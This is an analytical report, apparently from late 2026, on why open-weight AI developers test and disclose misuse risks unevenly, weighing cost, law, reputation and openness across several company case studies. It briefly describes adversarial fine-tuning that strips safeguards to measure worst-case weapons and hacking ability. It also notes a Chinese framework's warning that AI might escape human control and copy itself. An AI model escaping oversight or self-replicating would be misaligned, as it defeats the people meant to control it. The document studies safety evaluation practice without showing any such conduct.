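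In the index, as in the table, a hint that a company does something is not enough without details. But those two scores concern training data, not misuse tests, and they predate V4. The V4 model card would probably not have changed the first score, because in it DeepSeek mentions public and licensed data without naming any dataset.

### What DeepSeek's promised statement would add

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy should make future rows easier to fill in, if it still applies after the file disappeared from the company's website. 程 lists what the company promises to document for every release. The V4 card already includes most of it, such as the model's size, licence, intended uses and training data. The policy adds the model's known limitations and a statement confirming and explaining the risk assessment. In that statement, DeepSeek would have to name the domains covered and include any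 results from outside evaluators alongside its own.

That would fill the domains column and at least part of the scores column, and the results would come out with the model instead of months later. The policy requires guardrail-free testing for every model that DeepSeek plans to publish, so a confirmation would imply at least that level of testing, but not a test of a retrained model. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to name the comparison models, which the tier depends on, or to commission an outside review each time.

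DeepSeek could satisfy the promise with a brief statement that wouldn't be of much use. It could write that it had assessed a model in all four domains, found it weaker than the best open-weight model and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Readers would learn more than they did from the V4 card, but they couldn't check the comparison. If DeepSeek also published the scores and named the tests and rival models, another laboratory could download the weights and try to reproduce the result.

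But even a brief statement would change how to read a gap. Once DeepSeek has promised to publish one with every model, its publication rate should be close to the 95% in the example above, and a model card without the statement would suggest that something had gone wrong. A false statement would also be riskier than saying nothing, because an outside test or a former employee could contradict it.

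The promise on licences may be harder to keep. According to 程, DeepSeek's measures for open-weight releases include a licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms named in the policy. The V4 preview came with the MIT License, and NVIDIA lists the same licence for V4 Pro 0813. To keep the promise, DeepSeek would have to release its next open-weight model with added conditions or under a different licence. Attackers would ignore such terms, but businesses that host the model for others would have a reason to enforce them.

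## Why open-weight publishers test differently

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it retrained a copy as an attacker would. Google's technical report on Gemma 4 describes no weapons or hacking tests, and DeepSeek reported no misuse tests of its own with V4. The difference could come from money, law, the price of the tests, beliefs about risk and openness, or habits of secrecy. Several of these explanations are probably true, but they lead to different predictions. At some companies, one factor has changed while most others stayed the same, which helps to tell the explanations apart.

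### Tests that no customer pays for

Businesses that build on an open-weight model often pay its developer nothing. They download the weights or rent access from a cloud company, and they choose a model by price, speed and programming scores. If someone uses the same weights to attack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the loss. The developer would be paying for a misuse test that mostly benefits other people.

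A company interested only in profit would run a test when

*s* + *pL* > *c* + *d*

For the company, the benefits of a test are the extra sales or investment it brings in, plus the cost of a misuse scandal multiplied by the chance that the test prevents one. The costs are the price of the test and the expected cost of delaying or cancelling the release. Suppose a test costs $2 million, the expected delay costs $3 million, the results attract $1 million in sales, and the test has a 1% chance of preventing a scandal that would cost the company $100 million. The benefits come to $2 million and the costs to $5 million, so the company skips the test. If the same attack would do $10 billion of damage to other people, a 1% chance of preventing it is worth another $100 million, but the company doesn't count that. Laws and reputation matter because they turn some of the damage to others into a cost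 for the company.

Buyers don't seem to ask for misuse tests. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 opinion article in Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider to publicly claim that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now leaves risk evaluation to the customer for models it doesn't sell directly.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, mentions attention, investment, talent and business for Chinese cloud services as rewards for publishing weights. He adds that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve all their users while training the next model. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, are uncertain whether these commercial strategies are viable in the long term. A strong launch helps developers win all of these rewards, while testing a model for hacking ability doesn't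 help with any. If money is the main explanation, misuse testing should increase when an investor, a large buyer or a regulator starts to ask for it.

### The price of experts and equipment

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss required advanced training software and biology data from its own experts. A study with volunteers requires recruiting them and finding specialists to grade the results. A company short of chips and biologists might reasonably use those it has on its next model. In that case, every company would run the cheap tests, but only rich ones would run the expensive tests.

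Cost may well explain why few developers retrain a model with trillions of parameters, but it can hardly explain why some appear to skip inexpensive tests, such as multiple-choice ones. By the UK AI Security Institute's figures, ten full-length attempts at its simulated network attack cost about $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, excluding the cost of building the network. DeepSeek had the equipment for hacking exercises and paid for a human comparison of office work. Google has far more money than Thinking Machines, the American start-up that reported a fine-tuning study of its open-weight models.

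### Beliefs about risk, openness and publicity

A developer may sincerely think that its model is too far behind the leaders to add much risk. Meta gave this reason for Code World Model. If this belief explains how much companies test, they should test more as they catch up, and Moonshot's change in 2026 fits that pattern. But a company can't know that its model is behind in dangerous abilities without measuring them, so the belief is a better reason to skip expensive tests than cheap ones.

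Some people regard open release as a form of safety in itself, because it lets outsiders inspect the model and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, who doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable abilities elsewhere. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek argues in its December policy that open weights speed up research and let outsiders examine a model's behaviour.

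A developer who holds this view might test less before release and count on the community to find problems afterward. But they should also want to publish test results, since the argument depends on outsiders being able to see what a model does. The view is therefore a much better explanation for DeepSeek's decision to publish weights than for the lack of a misuse chapter in the V4 report.

Differences in what companies disclose could produce the same gaps even if every company ran the same tests. Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange. She argues that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money, while Chinese companies avoid publicity because regulators and investors are less likely to accept a model that looks risky. If she is right, Chinese developers test more than they publish, and they will publish more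 when they need to convince a different audience.

Like Chinese companies, the US government has kept test results private. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the government's CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the leaders of the Commerce Department couldn't decide what to do with them.

### What the law required in December 2026

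No rule in force obliged all six developers to test every open-weight release for misuse.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Developers of models on the EU market that pose "systemic risk", open or closed | Test the model, including with adversarial methods, and reduce systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Google | Assess four kinds of risk, including weapons and hacking |
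| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release |
| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessments, mainly about content |
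| China's draft export catalogue, October 2026 | Chinese exporters of listed technologies | No tests; would ban or restrict exports of some hacking technologies |

The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside Europe, and publishing weights for download can count as putting a model on the European market. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. It presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

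The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories are expected to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, which for open weights seems to include retraining. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risk, and give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. Meta publicly refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original signatories, and it is unclear whether any has joined since.

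The thresholds are based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger, and they leave out many open-weight models. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The training time OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b implies roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the processors ran at 40% of their rated speed. A 31-billion-parameter model like Gemma 4 would need about 54 trillion training tokens to cross even the EU threshold.

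California's law has no exemption for open weights. It covers catastrophic risks, including models that give expert-level help with weapons or carry out cyberattacks largely on their own. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they have written but doesn't prescribe particular tests. The law would be difficult to enforce against a company with no presence in the state.

China's main rules concern other dangers. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public, so they largely don't cover a company that only publishes weights. Webster describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for models hosted inside the country, especially on political censorship and monitoring. For example, Huawei and Zhejiang University made a "safe" version of DeepSeek's R1 to meet government standards. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*,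 reports that its makers wanted it to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal acts.

China's Cyberspace Administration has also published a governance framework, whose second version warns that AI might escape human control and copy itself, according to Chang and Hsiao. But the framework is guidance and doesn't require companies to publish tests. A Chinese developer that assigned its safety staff to legal duties would therefore have them check the hosted service's answers, which is roughly the testing that DeepSeek and Moonshot documented in 2025.

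### China's draft controls on hacking technology

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export rules much more closely related to misuse testing. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson who warned that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could do wider harm if non-state groups obtained them.

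China's draft export controls are lenient toward open-source developers. They exclude technology that is already public, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists open-source releases among the exports that could get automatic licences. Xie and Huang describe approval for these licences as close to immediate. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API or app, but installing one on servers abroad could fall under the controls, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

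It is unclear when a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as banned technology. If it did, an automatic licence presumably wouldn't help, because those licences ease restricted exports, not banned ones. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry had apparently not issued a final list by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register the listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad.

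Webster points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and infers that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely than political dissent to prompt tighter control, because the state already monitors its domestic internet closely. He wrote this two months before the October draft.

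### Open and closed models from the same company

OpenAI and Google each release the weights of some models and only host others. Both are rich American companies that signed the EU Code, and both promised in 2024 to set risk thresholds under the Seoul Commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes those commitments as an industry-led effort to identify red lines and plan what to do when a model crosses them. Comparing models within each company keeps its wealth, home country and general willingness to publish roughly constant.

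In its published study, OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in biology and hacking, but did not do the same with o3, the hosted model it used for comparison. Neither direct sales nor legal duty explains the extra work. gpt-oss was free to download. The European duties had begun only three days before its release, and its training probably fell below the EU threshold anyway. California had not yet passed its law.

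Google, by contrast, published severe-risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro but none of Gemma 4. Google knows how to run these tests and is willing to publish results, so neither cost nor a habit of secrecy explains the difference. But the two models differ in more than openness. Gemini is also more capable, earns money directly, and is much more likely to exceed the legal thresholds.

Google and OpenAI have similar resources but therefore made different choices about their open models. Google says it tests in proportion to risk, while OpenAI stressed that a release is permanent. Both reasons are plausible, but public attention may also have mattered. Gemma 4 was another release in a family that began in 2024, while gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and many people were waiting to see what the company would do.

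Legal duties alone also don't explain Meta's record well. Meta ran its most laborious published tests, the volunteer studies of Llama 3, in 2024, before the European and Californian duties applied. In 2026 it published biology and chemistry scores for Muse Glimmer, although it had refused to sign the Code and considered the model outside its own framework. Google, which had signed, published no such scores for Gemma 4.

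### OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second delay to the company's open-weight model, which had been due the following week. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. He said he didn't know how long this work would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

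The delay gave developers three more weeks to build on other models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's announcement, so a Chinese competitor got the attention that OpenAI had hoped for. In the inequality above, OpenAI accepted a larger *d* than it had planned for, with no obvious gain in direct sales, since people could use the model without paying OpenAI.

OpenAI's motives are harder to establish. It sells hosted models to businesses and governments, and a dangerous or merely ridiculous fault in the free weights could have damaged that business. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the open model, said at the time that OpenAI wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis", which suggests safety may not have been the only thing that needed more work. OpenAI was also preparing GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss.

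The published study supports OpenAI's stated reason. The company corrected a flawed biology test and created a new one in response to outside criticism. It hasn't published enough of the timetable to show how much of this work it did during the three weeks. It is also unclear whether a bad result would have stopped the release or only postponed it.

Concern for reputation and concern for safety would have led OpenAI to much the same decision in July 2025. They should lead to different decisions when fewer people are watching. A company that fears embarrassment has less reason to pay for thorough testing of its fifth open model than of its first, but a company that fears a disaster has more reason, because the fifth model will probably be more capable. OpenAI has not yet released a second general-purpose open-weight model that would show which concern drives its testing.

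### Moonshot from K2.5 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, and published the weights of all three. It filtered K3.1 Pro and tested it for hacking, but it isn't known to have done either for the earlier two. Its attachment to openness can't explain this difference.

Moonshot probably decided on the filter before the draft export controls became public, although officials may have warned the company about them. The draft came out eight days before Moonshot announced the filter, and it would be very hard to trace the hacking ability to particular data, then train and test two versions, in that time. The draft could still have influenced how Moonshot presented the work. In the statements AsiaOne quotes, the company refers to the cyber frontier and the benefits for defenders but doesn't mention export rules.

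Other pressures on Moonshot had been building since the summer. British and American government testers had published their assessment of K3, and the US science adviser had accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model. The Just Security article also mentions that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models by training on their outputs. These pressures gave Moonshot good reason to look responsible abroad. The model had also become much better at hacking, which gave Moonshot a safety reason to act.

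Other Chinese companies made similar announcements within six weeks. Tencent described limits on Hy4's cybersecurity data on 4 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with reduced attack ability in mid-November, and DeepSeek posted its policy on 3 December. The timing suggests a common cause, since four companies are unlikely to have changed their minds independently so quickly. The cause could be government pressure, a general jump in hacking ability, or the wish not to look careless next to a rival that had just acted.

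Export law may not fully explain why Alibaba weakened Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company kept the model closed and charges $1.50 per million input tokens. Under the October draft, selling access through an API would not count as exporting the model, so Alibaba did not need to weaken it to sell access this way. Alibaba may have done so because it wanted to install the model on foreign customers' servers later, or to avoid responsibility for attacks made through its own service.

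### DeepSeek from R1 to the December policy

DeepSeek's two papers on R1 offer the cleanest comparison because both cover the same model. The January 2025 paper had almost nothing about misuse, while the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September included safety tests and a warning about fine-tuning. DeepSeek's country and degree of openness hadn't changed in those eight months, but it had submitted its work to reviewers whose approval it needed.

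Seven months later, with no journal involved, DeepSeek published the V4 preview and a long technical report that included no misuse tests. The company had already shown that it could run at least simple safety tests and that it understood the danger of retraining, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. This is good evidence that DeepSeek discloses more when somebody it needs asks it to.

Then DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment of the August version and wrote its December policy. The model had improved since April, and outside interest in it had grown. CAISI and FAR.AI had both tested the April version. DeepSeek also appears to have been seeking investment, since a November Yicai headline mentions 31 investors in a possible funding round. If Sun is right that fundraising encourages American companies to publish, it may have encouraged DeepSeek too.

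European law may also have influenced DeepSeek. The four areas in its policy closely match the systemic risks that signatories to the EU Code must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The policy also uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which fits the Code's division of responsibilities. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect eleven days before DeepSeek released the model that Concordia AI assessed. The European AI Office selected Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

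This evidence is circumstantial. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework that Concordia helped to write, and the vocabulary may have come from there, or from international discussion that shaped both documents. The published accounts of the policy don't give European law as a reason. According to ChinaTechNews's summary, DeepSeek says it wants to keep the benefits of open weights while controlling the risks. In an earlier document on its training methods, the company had already described its approach as open-source and written of promoting "technological inclusivity". Its belief in openness evidently didn't prevent it from adopting stricter tests.

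### Whether uneven testing shows weak incentives

The argument that incentives are weak rests on how often testing or disclosure follows outside pressure. DeepSeek added safety material for a journal but omitted it when no journal was involved. Google documented severe-risk tests for the product it sells but not for the model it gives away. Four Chinese companies announced changes soon after governments publicly raised concerns about AI hacking. Buyers rarely ask for misuse tests, and the laws that require them don't cover many of the models people download. On this reading, companies do roughly what customers, regulators and reviewers demand, which has not been very much for open-weight models.

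There is a decent case against explaining these differences by legal and commercial incentives. OpenAI delayed a free model and ran a test that no law required. Thinking Machines also studied its models' worst-case abilities after fine-tuning. Moonshot gave up some of its model's security skill, which paying customers might have wanted. Uneven testing can also be sensible, because a company with a fixed budget should spend more of it on the models most likely to be dangerous. OpenAI published its method for malicious fine-tuning only in August 2025, and new safety practices take time to spread in any industry, even when everyone has good reason to adopt them.

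The argument that developers have weak incentives is stronger for publishing results than for testing. Publishing a score takes little effort once the test has been run, so an unpublished result suggests that the company saw little to gain from publishing it or something to lose. Missing results are weaker evidence about incentives to test, because a company may have run tests it didn't report. The exceptions also show that incentives vary between companies. OpenAI had a valuable hosted business to protect and its first release drew a great deal of attention, so it could have tested thoroughly for purely commercial reasons that a less prominent developer wouldn't share.

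### What the cases can and cannot separate

Cost is a good explanation for why retraining studies on very large models are rare, but it doesn't explain the differences in testing generally, because Google and DeepSeek both left cheap tests out of their reports. A developer's country can't fully explain the differences either, since OpenAI and Google differ from each other about as much as some American and Chinese developers do. A belief in openness doesn't explain the changes at Moonshot and DeepSeek, because both kept publishing weights throughout.

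The evidence suggests that disclosure habits explain some of the difference, but not how much. The two versions of the R1 paper show that the safety material DeepSeek published depended on its audience, but they don't show whether DeepSeek tested V4. The same uncertainty applies to Gemma 4.

The effects of law, reputation and rising capability are much harder to separate, because all three changed together in 2026. Models got better at hacking, which led governments to respond and brought companies under more scrutiny. The timing of Moonshot's filter makes it less likely that the published export draft was the original cause, but doesn't rule out private pressure from officials. Alibaba's filter is on a closed model, which is evidence against export law as the cause but fits almost any other explanation.

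Outsiders would learn more about developers' motives from a misuse test that clearly stopped a release than from any of these cases. None of the six developers appears to have announced that it withheld a model's weights because of such a result. So far, the sacrifices they have visibly made are a three-week delay at OpenAI and a filter at Moonshot that lowered one test score by less than ten points.
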